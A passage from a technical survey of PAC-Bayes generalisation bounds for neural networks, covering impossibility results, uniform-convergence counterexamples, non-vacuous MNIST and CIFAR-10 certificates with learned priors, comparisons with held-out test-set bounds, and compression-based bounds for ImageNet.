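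A learner with low risk must mostly predict −1 well below the boundary and +1 well above it. In between, the probability of +1 under Q must jump by an amount of order 1/m at some training example. If we keep the other examples fixed and move this one through the interval I between its neighbours, the order of the examples stays the same, so the jump moves with the example and each position in I gives a different posterior. No single prior can be close to most of these posteriors. For at least a quarter of the positions, the divergence from the prior is at least of order ln|I|/m², ignoring smaller factors.

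The theorem is informative only for extremely large n. With m = 2 and γ = 1/4, the second condition always holds unless Φ exceeds 8, which requires an n whose number of digits is itself a number with hundreds of billions of digits. For 64-bit inputs the theorem therefore rules out nothing, at any sample size. It forces the sample size to grow only like log* n, the number of times we must take a logarithm to bring n down to 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, this is 5 for n = 2^64. Livni and Moran regard this weak dependence on n as perhaps the biggest caveat to their result.

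According to the NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020), reviewers objected that the theorem concerns a loose version of the bound and a one-dimensional task of little practical interest. Livni and Moran answered that Seeger's kl version can fail too, and that the result applies to any family that contains the thresholds, such as linear classifiers in many dimensions.

The theorem does not rule out the bounds in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021), where the prior may depend on a larger pool of examples from which the training set is drawn at random. At most 2m + 1 thresholds differ on a pool of 2m points, so a uniform prior over these keeps the KL divergence to at most ln(2m + 1) nats for any n. However, *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2022) constructs convex problems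 in which both the classical bound and a conditional one are vacuous with a probability that does not shrink as the sample grows. That result covers only particular priors, so others might still give useful bounds.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first measured real networks. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on m MNIST images, for different values of m. They trained on one image at a time until 99% of the training images had a score gap of at least 10 between the correct label and the runner-up. The test error fell as m^(−0.43), while the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as m^0.4 and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m.

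The norm-based bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues contain both quantities, and grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the network makes about 2.7 times fewer errors, but the bounds get almost five times worse. The distance alone would not make the bounds grow, since m^0.4 divided by √m shrinks slowly as m increases. The bounds scaled better when the batches were larger, so their growth is partly a product of the training settings.

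Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the requirement that the gap |R(h) − R_S(h)| be small for every classifier h in some set at once. To give uniform convergence its best chance, they make the set as small as possible by discarding a fraction δ of all possible training samples and keeping only the classifiers that the learner produces from the rest.

In their linear example, each input has a short part x₁ and a long part x₂ with D coordinates. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The short part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m and m is the number of training examples. The long part is Gaussian noise, independent of the label, with variance 32/D per coordinate. The learner starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which gives weights w₁ = 2mu for the short part and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ for the long part. The classifier outputs the sign of w₁·x₁ +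 w₂·x₂.

The short part adds 4y to the score of every example. On a new example, the long part adds random noise with standard deviation about 1 if D = 1000m, so the classifier errs on about 4 in 100,000. On a training example, the long part adds about 32y, because w₂ contains that example.

If we reverse the sign of x₂ in every training example and keep the labels, the score becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets all of these examples wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. If we discard at most a quarter of all samples, some sample and its reversal must both remain. The set then contains a classifier with risk at most ε and an error rate of 1 on one of the remaining samples, so the best uniform bound is at least 1 − ε.

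In the second example, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 1,000 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points m grew from 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset, which again has the same distribution as the original. Its decision boundary evidently bends around individual training points, in places where new points almost never fall.

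### Which PAC-Bayes bounds this covers

The argument applies to PAC-Bayes bounds converted from the Gibbs classifier to a deterministic network. Nagarajan and Kolter treat the two standard conversions, allowing the best possible prior and a separate best posterior for each network. The first conversion adds the difference in error between the network and its noisy version. In the linear example, this bound cannot fall below about e^(−3/2) ≈ 0.22, however small the true risk. When the true risk is small, the bound is therefore loose but not vacuous, even in the practical sense. The second conversion uses score gaps, as Neyshabur and colleagues do, and gives a bound close to 1.

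The argument does not cover bounds on the Gibbs classifier itself, which can be good in the linear example. Suppose the short part has ten coordinates. A posterior that keeps w₁ with moderate noise and draws w₂ from a narrow Gaussian prior centred at zero has a KL divergence from the prior of about 5 nats and misclassifies about 0.2% of examples. With m = 1000, its certified risk is below 2%. For a posterior centred at the learned w₂, keeping the true error near 10% requires a KL divergence of over 50 nats per training example, which makes the bound useless. The tight bound is therefore available only for a classifier that discards the noise stored in the learned w₂. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that successful bounds for compressed or noisy networks work this way.

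Nagarajan and Kolter also exclude networks trained with explicit regularisation, and hypothetical one-sided bounds. The second exclusion matters because every classifier in their reduced set has a risk of at most ε, so R(h) − R_S(h) never exceeds ε. Uniform convergence fails only because the training error can be far above the risk, which is not a problem for an upper bound on risk. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this, but they know of no existing tool that bounds only R(h) − R_S(h).

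### A reply that uses stand-in classifiers

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, agree that uniform convergence fails for the learned classifier h in such examples. They apply it to a surrogate classifier Q instead, and split the expected gap into three parts:

E[R(h) − R_S(h)] = E[R(h) − R(Q)] + E[R(Q) − R_S(Q)] + E[R_S(Q) − R_S(h)].

Uniform convergence then only has to control the middle term. In one of their examples, inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the learner errs only on the exact opposites of its training strings. It therefore misclassifies every string in a dataset made of those opposites, which is as likely to be drawn as the training set. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training string and redraws them at random for each prediction. It has the same expected risk as the learner, but its error on the opposites falls to about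 2^(−k). With 1,000 training strings of 200 bits, discarding 20 bits of each is enough for their formula to bound the expected gap by about 0.02.

I think this is a good answer to the claim that uniform convergence cannot be part of an explanation, but it does not give a bound for a real network. Someone has to find the surrogate, and in this problem the construction made clear which information to discard. If the surrogate discards all of the information or none of it, the decomposition is a tautology.

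Natural images also need not resemble distributions built to make a bound fail. This objection is strongest against Livni and Moran's theorem, where the distribution is tailored to the learner. Later work replaces the single bad distribution with an average over many. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask whether any estimate computed from the sample is usually close to the true risk when the distribution is also drawn at random from a family. They prove that no tight bound exists for algorithms with certain inductive biases that make them unstable, and that one exists for algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable. An earlier paper, *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), gives an example with 11 labels in which an estimate has at most a 60% chance of coming within 0.45 of the true risk. Whether trained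 image classifiers are stable enough to have a tight bound is an empirical question.

### What a tight bound requires of the prior

*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best value over all posteriors depends only on how the training error is distributed under the prior. The architecture and the number of weights matter only through that distribution.

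Let p be the prior probability of drawing a network with no training errors, and let Q be the prior P restricted to such networks. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p), and the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound limits the Gibbs risk to about 1 − p^(1/m), where m is the number of training examples.

If labels are drawn uniformly at random from ten classes, the average p is 10^(−m) for any prior fixed in advance. A tight bound on real data therefore needs a prior that makes real labels far easier to fit than random ones.

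Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate that for a bound by Olivier Catoni to guarantee 1.5% error with 60,000 examples and 96.5% confidence, the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10^(−12) of its mass on networks with under 1.65% training error. They argue that this is demanding. A prior that sorted the digits perfectly into 20 groups, but labelled the groups at random, would put only 1.9 × 10^(−20) of its mass on such networks.

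The threshold depends heavily on the use of Catoni's bound, which is loose when errors are rare. With the kl form, p = 10^(−390) is enough for the same guarantee. Even 400 perfectly sorted groups with random labels would give a limit of 1.54%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would place weaker requirements on the prior, but their structural result still applies to the kl form.

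We don't know p for large networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate a chance of one in 10^360,000,000 that random initialisation would produce a close behavioural copy of Pythia 31M, a small language model. This is about 27 nats per weight. But the estimate covers only a region around one trained network, and their method tends to underestimate the region's size. All the networks that fit the data equally well could together have far more mass. Merging weight vectors that compute the same function can also reduce the divergence, and *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) proves that no posterior with the same predictions can have a smaller divergence than the merged one.

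A good prior does not guarantee good learning either. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) constructs cases in which a good posterior lies within 10 nats of the prior, but a PAC-Bayes learning rule with a fixed trade-off parameter converges to a higher risk. Minimising the certified bound itself would avoid this, because 10 nats add almost nothing to the bound when the sample is large. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) show in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that learning the prior from part of the sample can make a vacuous bound non-vacuous.

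### Proved and observed failures

Livni and Moran proved that the bounds must fail for thresholds over a large enough domain, whatever the learner, if the prior is fixed before the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter proved failure in the linear example for the two standard conversions to a deterministic classifier. Their result for the two spheres is partly empirical because it relies on the measured errors of a trained network. The growth of norm-based bounds on MNIST and the huge divergences under a standard Gaussian prior are only observations about particular formulas and training settings. None of these theorems rules out a tight bound for the Gibbs version of an image classifier.

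## MNIST networks: optimised posteriors and learned priors

John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks in 2001, but their networks had two hidden units and a few hundred training examples. After training, they moved one weight at a time to find how far it could go before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and set the noise on that weight accordingly. This method fails in a large network, where almost any single weight can move a long way without affecting the error, but moving thousands of them together would ruin the classifier. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy replaced the weight-by-weight test with a direct search for the posterior with the lowest bound. To their knowledge, they computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples.

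### Searching for a posterior

Dziugaite and Roy made MNIST a binary problem, classifying digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images. The posterior Q adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight, so each weight has a mean and a variance to optimise. They started the means at the trained weights and ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the bound.

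The bound is hard to minimise directly. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction, so the classification error has no useful gradient. The search therefore uses a smooth loss that is never smaller than the error. It also uses the square-root form of the theorem, because the kl inversion has no closed formula and is almost flat when the bound is close to 1. At each step the program draws one noisy copy of the network and computes its gradient, which is correct on average. These shortcuts affect only which Q the search finds. The theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so Dziugaite and Roy could evaluate the final Q with the classification error itself and the tighter kl form.

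The prior is centred at the random initial weights and has the same variance λ for every weight. The grid of prior widths described earlier consists of the variances 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …. The bound for the j-th variance may fail with probability 6δ/(π²j²), and these probabilities add up to δ because the sum of 1/j² over all j is π²/6. Neighbouring variances differ by only 1%, so rounding λ to the grid barely loosens the bound. Using the j-th variance adds 2 ln j + ln(π²/6) nats to the complexity term. At j = 370, where the search begins, this is the 12 nats mentioned earlier.

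The training error of the Gibbs classifier is an average over infinitely many noisy networks, so it cannot be computed exactly. Dziugaite and Roy estimated it from 150,000 networks drawn from Q, then used a further tail bound, with failure probability 0.01, to bound the true average from above. This added only 0.001 or 0.002 to the estimate. The main theorem has its own failure probability, δ = 0.025, so the final bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.965.

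| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, trained network | Training error, Gibbs | Test error, Gibbs | KL(Q‖P) in nats | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
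| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |

All six bounds are well below 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss, and they grow slowly with network size. The largest network has five times as many weights as the one in the first row, but its divergence is only two thirds larger. By contrast, Dziugaite and Roy note that bounds that count parameters are already vacuous on MNIST for a network with 72 units in its first layer, which has more weights than there are training images.

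We can check the first row by hand. We add 12 nats for the choice of variance and about 15 for the confidence term, which is ln(m/δ) in the older version of the theorem used here, to the 5,144 nats. Dividing by m − 1 gives c ≈ 0.094. The largest p with kl(0.028‖p) ≤ 0.094 is 0.161. The square-root form would give 0.028 + √(0.094/2) ≈ 0.245 for the same posterior.

The bound is still about five times the test error of the Gibbs classifier, and almost all of the gap comes from the divergence KL(Q‖P). For the bound to fall to 0.05 at the same training error, the divergence would have to be about 300 nats.

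The search probably did not find the best Gaussian posterior either, because the square-root form misjudges the trade between training error and divergence. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, differentiate the kl inversion directly. If q is the training error, c the right-hand side of the theorem and p the resulting limit, then small changes in them satisfy

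dp = [ dc + ( ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) − ln(q/p) ) dq ] / [ (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p ].

In the first row of the table, reducing training error by one percentage point lowers the bound from this formula as much as reducing the divergence by about 1,040 nats. In the square-root form, the equivalent is about 480 nats. A search guided by the square root will therefore give up too much accuracy to reduce divergence, although the smooth loss, which overstates the error, may partly offset this.

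The bound applies to the Gibbs classifier, not the trained network, but the two are close. Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 networks from each optimised posterior and measured their distance from its centre, relative to the noise. With genuine labels, all of them were further from the centre than the network produced by ordinary training. The trained network therefore lies inside a large region of weights with a low average error, as their hypothesis about stochastic gradient descent (SGD) requires.

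### Random labels again

The same procedure gave the vacuous bound described earlier, about 0.99 after kl inversion, for a network that had memorised coin-toss labels. The divergence for that network's posterior was about 39 times larger than for the same kind of network trained on genuine labels, so the bound distinguishes a network that learned something from one that memorised.

Setting Q equal to the prior would have given a better bound than 0.99. The divergence is then zero and the training error is about 1/2, which gives a bound of about 0.52. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50%, but it had reached only 11% after 500,000 steps. So gradient descent on the bound can end far from the optimum, at least when it starts from a network that has memorised its data, and better posteriors may exist for the genuine labels too.

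### Letting part of the data choose the prior

A random initialisation contains no information about digits, so Q has to pay for everything the network learned. The obvious remedy is a prior that has already learned from some digits. Split the sample into S₁ and S₂, train a network on S₁, and put the centre of the prior at the resulting weights. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) writes out the bound for this case. With m now the number of examples in S₂ only, it is

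kl( R_{S₂}(G) ‖ R(G) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P_{S₁}) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / m.

The same proof applies because, once S₁ is given, P_{S₁} is a fixed distribution and S₂ is a fresh sample that had no influence on it. Alquier describes this as applying the bound conditionally on the first part. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any given S₁, so it also holds with at least that probability over the draw of both parts. The posterior may depend on both parts, because the theorem covers all posteriors at once. However, only the examples in S₂ count towards the training error and m. A larger S₁ gives a better prior but leaves a smaller m to divide the divergence by.

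Dziugaite and Roy tried to avoid the split in a second paper, *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018). Differential privacy limits how much any single example can change the output of an algorithm. A prior learned privately from the whole sample depends on it so weakly that a PAC-Bayes bound still holds, with a correction that loosens it. On MNIST with ten labels, the best bound was 0.21, for a classifier with a test error of 0.12, while a classifier with a test error of 0.06 had a bound of 0.65. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues report these figures in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020) and point out that Dziugaite and Roy justified the privacy condition only in the limit of long training. Splitting the sample is simpler and has since given much better results.

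It might seem that a learned prior only makes up for our ignorance of the true distribution, and that somebody who knew the distribution could choose an equally good prior without looking at any data. Dziugaite and colleagues show that this is wrong. Their argument uses a linear version of the bound,

R(G) ≤ R_S(G)/β + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / ( 2β(1 − β)m ),

with β between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. For a given learning rule, the data-independent prior that minimises the expected value of this bound is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. Computing it requires the true distribution, so it marks the limit of what a prior fixed in advance can achieve.

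They then adapt Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem, in which a few coordinates indicate the label and 1,000 others are only noise. The learner goes through 100 examples once, with a step of size 1/t for the t-th example, so the earliest examples leave the most noise in the weights. No prior fixed in advance can predict that noise, and even the ideal one gives a linear bound above 1. A prior based on the first 24 examples already contains most of the noise, and the bound computed from the other 76 is about 0.15. The linear form exaggerates the contrast somewhat. With no training errors, kl inversion would give a bound of about 0.44 for the ideal fixed prior, which is poor but better than random guessing.

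Real networks show a similar pattern. Dziugaite and colleagues ran SGD twice from the same initial weights, once on all the data and once on only the first part. Both runs started with the same examples in the same order. The larger the first part, the closer the two sets of final weights were. They also replaced the missing examples with fresh ones from the same distribution, which gives an estimate of the best possible centre for a Gaussian prior. Once the first part made up 40% of the data, the fresh examples no longer helped. With a posterior centred on the weights found by ordinary SGD, the best bound on MNIST was about 0.11. Stopping SGD at a lower training error made the bound looser, apparently because late training moves the weights in ways that are hard to predict from the first part of the data.

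Minimising the bound gave tighter results than accepting the weights that SGD had found. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units, trained to classify all ten digits, a prior centred on random weights gave an average test error of 0.116 and an average bound of 0.303. Using 70% of the data for the prior reduced these averages to 0.022 and 0.031. On CIFAR-10, a residual network (one with shortcut connections between layers) with 270,000 weights had a bound of about 0.23 and an error of about 0.2, compared with an error of about 0.16 under ordinary training.

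### Certificates for larger networks

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call a certified bound a risk certificate, and they improved the search as well as the prior. Their main training objective replaces Pinsker's inequality with kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q below p, which is tighter whenever p is below 1/4. It leads to

R(G) ≤ ( √(R_S(G) + c/2) + √(c/2) )².

The results fit the exact trade-off above. For a fully connected MNIST network with a random prior, the square-root objective gave a training error of 0.153 with 0.081 nats per example, while the new objective gave 0.095 with 0.138. The new objective also gave a better certificate (0.316 against 0.330) and a lower test error (0.092 against 0.141).

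The table gives the best certificate they report for each setting with Gaussian noise. The guessing level is 0.9 throughout because both datasets have ten labels. "Centre of the prior" means the single network at the prior's centre, which was trained only on the data used to learn the prior.

| Network | Share of data used for the prior | Certificate | Test error, Gibbs | Test error, centre of the prior |
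|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 0.316 | 0.092 | 0.879 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 0.217 | 0.051 | 0.948 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.0155 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 0.290 | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 0.238 | 0.216 | 0.217 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.195 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
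| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.149 |

The 15-layer network has about 13 million weights, and its better certificate is within two percentage points of its test error. Every weight adds its own term to KL(Q‖P), so the certificate can be this tight only because the posterior stays very close to the prior.

The certificates for learned priors seem to be slightly too low. The convolutional MNIST network has a training error of 0.0127. With 30,000 images left for the bound, the theorem gives at least 0.0157, even if the divergence is zero. The corresponding minimum for the last row of the table is 0.168. The printed values fit the formula if m is the size of the whole training set, including the images used for the prior. The correction for these two networks would be about one percentage point at most.

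### The case for a held-out test set

Anyone willing to set aside part of the data could do something much simpler, which is to train on the rest and count errors on the part set aside. For a classifier fixed before the test, the number of errors k among M test examples follows a binomial distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is no larger than

the largest p for which Σ (M choose i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(M−i) ≥ δ, with i running from 0 to k.

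The binomial bound is the highest error rate at which k or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ. It needs no prior and no noise, and it applies to the deterministic network that people want to use.

Bounds computed from held-out data are tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds. Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds of about 0.03 from held-out data and 0.161 to 0.223 from PAC-Bayes. For Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' convolutional MNIST network, the network at the centre of the learned prior makes 104 errors on the 10,000 test images. This gives a binomial bound of 0.0126 with δ = 0.025, compared with a PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.0155 for the Gibbs classifier. For their 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, the binomial bound is 0.156 and the certificate is 0.167.

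These binomial bounds use 10,000 extra images, but a small test set would be enough. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also trained the 15-layer network in the ordinary way on 95% of the training data, used the other 5% for tuning, and measured a test error of 0.141. At that rate, a test on 2,500 fresh images would give a binomial bound of about 0.156. So with nearly the same amount of data, ordinary training with a small test set gives a better network and a better guarantee.

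PAC-Bayes bounds should have the best chance of beating test-set bounds when data are scarce, because setting examples aside for testing then hurts the classifier. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma, Burt and Turner tested this with samples of 30 examples. They used synthetic tasks with one-dimensional inputs and two labels, which were simple enough for them to optimise everything. Using 80,000 practice tasks, they trained one system to choose the prior and posterior that minimised the average PAC-Bayes bound. In one version, the system also learned the convex function in the theorem. They trained another system to produce classifiers that minimised average test-set error, then compared the two systems' bounds on new tasks.

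The best PAC-Bayes bounds, with 40% of the data used for the prior, were slightly tighter than any bound from the Chernoff method, a common approximation to the binomial bound. The exact binomial test-set bound, with 12 examples for training and 18 for testing, was tighter still, but its classifiers had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes classifiers with the same split.

Part of the reason is the PAC-Bayes proof itself. Foong and his co-authors show that no choice of convex function can give a tighter bound, on average, than the kl form with the term ln(2√m) removed. When Q equals P, that idealised form is the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial bound. For a classifier that makes one error on 18 test examples, with δ = 0.1, the binomial bound is 0.20, the Chernoff bound is 0.24, and the PAC-Bayes theorem with Q = P gives 0.35. With tens of thousands of examples, the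 differences are very small. Whether a different kind of PAC-Bayes bound could reduce to the binomial one is an open problem.

### What the PAC-Bayes bound offers in return

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reply that their method can use all the data for learning and still certify the result, which they call self-certified learning. This is a real advantage with a random prior, because the posterior does all the learning and the bound needs no separate sample, but with a learned prior the advantage is mostly theoretical so far. The posterior can be trained on every image, yet in the table above it is hardly more accurate than the centre of the prior, which was trained on only 50% or 70% of them. Other objectives let the posterior move further from the prior. For the 9-layer network with a prior trained on half of the data, one of them lowered the test error from 0.252 to 0.231, but its certificate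 was 0.373 instead of 0.290.

The bound can also guide training. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 networks with different settings on a tenth of MNIST, and found that networks with lower certificates generally had lower test errors. They then used the certificate instead of a validation set to choose the settings for their other experiments. This choice requires a union bound, but even 42 million combinations would add only ln(42,000,000)/30,000 ≈ 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the theorem. The divergence penalty also limits overfitting. Training the posterior for 1,000 passes did no harm, whereas the prior, which they trained without that penalty, overfitted easily unless they randomly switched off units during training.

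Neither point is decisive for somebody with plenty of data, who can also use a validation set to choose settings. Dziugaite and colleagues concede that if the aim is the tightest guarantee, most of any extra data should go into training, with a small fraction left for a test. They defend PAC-Bayes by arguing that a held-out bound "merely certifies that a learned classifier generalizes" and is useless for understanding why.

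### Explanation or measurement

Whether a bound with a learned prior explains any more depends on how much of the learning happens after the prior is trained. If Q equals P, the theorem reduces to a test-set bound with an unnecessary ln(2√m) added. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 certificate is close to this case, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats per example, or less than 20 nats in total, for a network with 13 million weights. The network learned practically everything from the 35,000 images used to train the prior. The bound does not explain why training on those images produces an error rate of 15% rather than 90%, which was the original question. García-Pérez and colleagues leave learned priors out of their study for this reason, saying that on CIFAR-10 the approach "becomes equivalent to a train-test split pipeline" with extra complexity.

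Dziugaite and colleagues' bounds for ordinary SGD are more informative. They centre the posterior on the weights SGD found using all the data, and the divergence measures how far these are from the weights SGD would have reached on the earlier data alone. A small divergence therefore shows a kind of stability in SGD. This stability can explain why training on the later data does not lead to overfitting, but it does not explain why training on the earlier data succeeded, which is only measured. Their MNIST bound fell from 0.303 to 0.031 when 70% of the data went into the prior, which gives a rough idea of how much that measurement contributes.

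By this standard, the early bounds of 0.161 to 0.223 explain more than the later ones of 0.0155 because their prior used no data, even though they are much looser. Progress with data-free priors has been slower. García-Pérez and colleagues present what they call the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues already had certificates for CIFAR-10 with learned priors, so what is new is the use of priors centred on random weights.

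*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) replaces distributions over weights with a prior on the space of data. It reports certificates for six MNIST classifiers, from a linear one with 7,850 parameters to a convolutional network with 4.2 million. None exceeds 0.103, and those for the deep convolutional networks are between 0.088 and 0.094, with test errors of 0.008 to 0.010. The certificates do not grow with the number of parameters, but they are still about ten times the test error and far above the 0.0155 that a learned prior achieves. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' 13-million-weight network is a counterexample to the paper's claim that bounds based on weights become vacuous for large networks even with a prior learned from part of the data, though the claim may hold for the posteriors the paper tested.

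## Compressed networks, from ImageNet classifiers to language models

Under a Gaussian prior, every weight adds its own term to KL(Q‖P). If the prior instead favours networks with short descriptions, the divergence depends on the network's compressed size in bits. A network with millions of weights can compress to a small file if most of the weights are zero, or if a few numbers determine all of them. Such a prior needs no training data. It gave the first non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1000 categories, and later for language models.

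### What a file costs

Before seeing the data, fix a file format in which every string of bits decodes to at most one classifier. Also choose positive numbers a(1), a(2), a(3), … with a sum of at most 1. If the file for a classifier h has L bits, let the prior weight of h be a(L)·2^(−L). There are only 2^L strings of length L, so all the weights together come to at most 1, and scaling them up to exactly 1 only helps. Now let Q put all its weight on h:

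KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) ≤ L ln 2 + ln(1/a(L)).

Each bit adds 0.69 nats, and the last term accounts for encoding the length. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) gives equal weight to all lengths up to 2^72 bits, which adds 50 nats. Making a(L) proportional to 1/L² adds about 2 ln L, or 28 nats for a file of a million bits. Both are tiny compared with the 693,000 nats for the file itself. Q puts all its probability on one classifier, so the Gibbs classifier always returns that classifier's label, and the bound applies to an ordinary deterministic network.

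With no training errors, the kl form limits the risk to about 1 − 2^(−L/m). At one bit per example this limit is 1/2, so with a million examples the file must be smaller than a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, for the bound to beat a coin toss. The table gives the largest file the bound allows for a million examples, in kilobytes, leaving out the small logarithmic terms.

| Training error | Bound of 0.4 | Bound of 0.5 | Bound of 0.999 |
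|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 125 | 1,246 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 66 | 1,063 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 15 | 762 |

A million weights stored as 32-bit numbers take 4,000 kilobytes, more than any entry in the table. The last column is the error rate of guessing among 1000 labels. A file can therefore be much larger for ImageNet than for a two-label problem before the bound becomes vacuous in the practical sense.

### The first ImageNet bound

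Zhou and colleagues started from MobileNet 0.5, a small image classifier whose weights take 5.93 MiB. They set 67% of the weights to zero and replaced the others with entries from a short codebook, which reduced the file to 452 KiB. Then they added as much Gaussian noise to the remaining weights as the network could tolerate without losing accuracy, which saved the equivalent of another 102 KiB. (With noise, the bound applies to a Gibbs classifier again.)

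The effective size of 350 KiB corresponds to 1.99 million nats, or 1.55 nats per image. The noisy network misclassified 35% of its training images, and the largest p with kl(0.35‖p) ≤ 1.55 is 0.965, which matches the published bound of 96.5%. The bound is non-vacuous because guessing has an error rate of 99.9%, but it is far above the pruned network's validation error of 40%. The same approach gave a bound of 46% on MNIST, which has ten labels.

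Zhou and colleagues call the bounds "far from tight" and estimate that a sharp bound would require a 30 KiB network with 10% training error and 30% test error. The kl form would give such a network a bound of about 32%.

They also proved that a learning method that overfits cannot, on average, produce classifiers with short descriptions. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks on labels with varying amounts of randomness. All the networks could lose half their weights with practically no damage, even the one trained on completely random labels. When more weights were removed, training accuracy fell faster for the networks trained on more random labels.

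### Training inside a random subspace

Pruning starts from a network that has already used all of its weights. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, instead restricted training from the start. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Aw,

where θ₀ is the random initialisation, A is a fixed random matrix, and w is a short vector of d numbers. A random seed generates both θ₀ and A, so only w has to go into the file. During training they rounded the entries of w to a few levels and learned the levels themselves. Arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common levels, then compressed the result. A larger d lowers the training error but lengthens the file, so they tried several values and paid a few extra bits for the choice.

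The best MNIST file took 0.38 KB, compared with 6.23 KiB for Zhou and colleagues. The table gives bounds on the error rate, in per cent, at 95% confidence. None of the priors used the dataset for which the bound was computed.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | Random subspace | Random subspace, starting from a network trained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 46.5 | 32.8 | 28.2 |
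| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet | 96.5 | 93.5 | – |

The 58.2% figure for CIFAR-10 predates the 2025 bounds that García-Pérez and colleagues presented as the first for that dataset, and its calculation already used a prior built around random weights.

For ImageNet, the paper's text reports an error bound of 94.1% rather than 93.5%, with a 46.3 KB file for a network called MobileViT. A file of that size contributes about 0.2 nats per training image to the bound. Under the kl form, a bound of 94% then implies that the compressed network misclassified almost three quarters of its training images. Lotfi and colleagues made the file much smaller than MobileNet's, but lost so much accuracy that the bound hardly changed.

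The same paper reports a far better ImageNet bound of 40.9%, but this bound relies on a learned prior, centred on a network trained on part of ImageNet, and not on compression alone. Lotfi and colleagues do not treat it as an explanation of generalisation.

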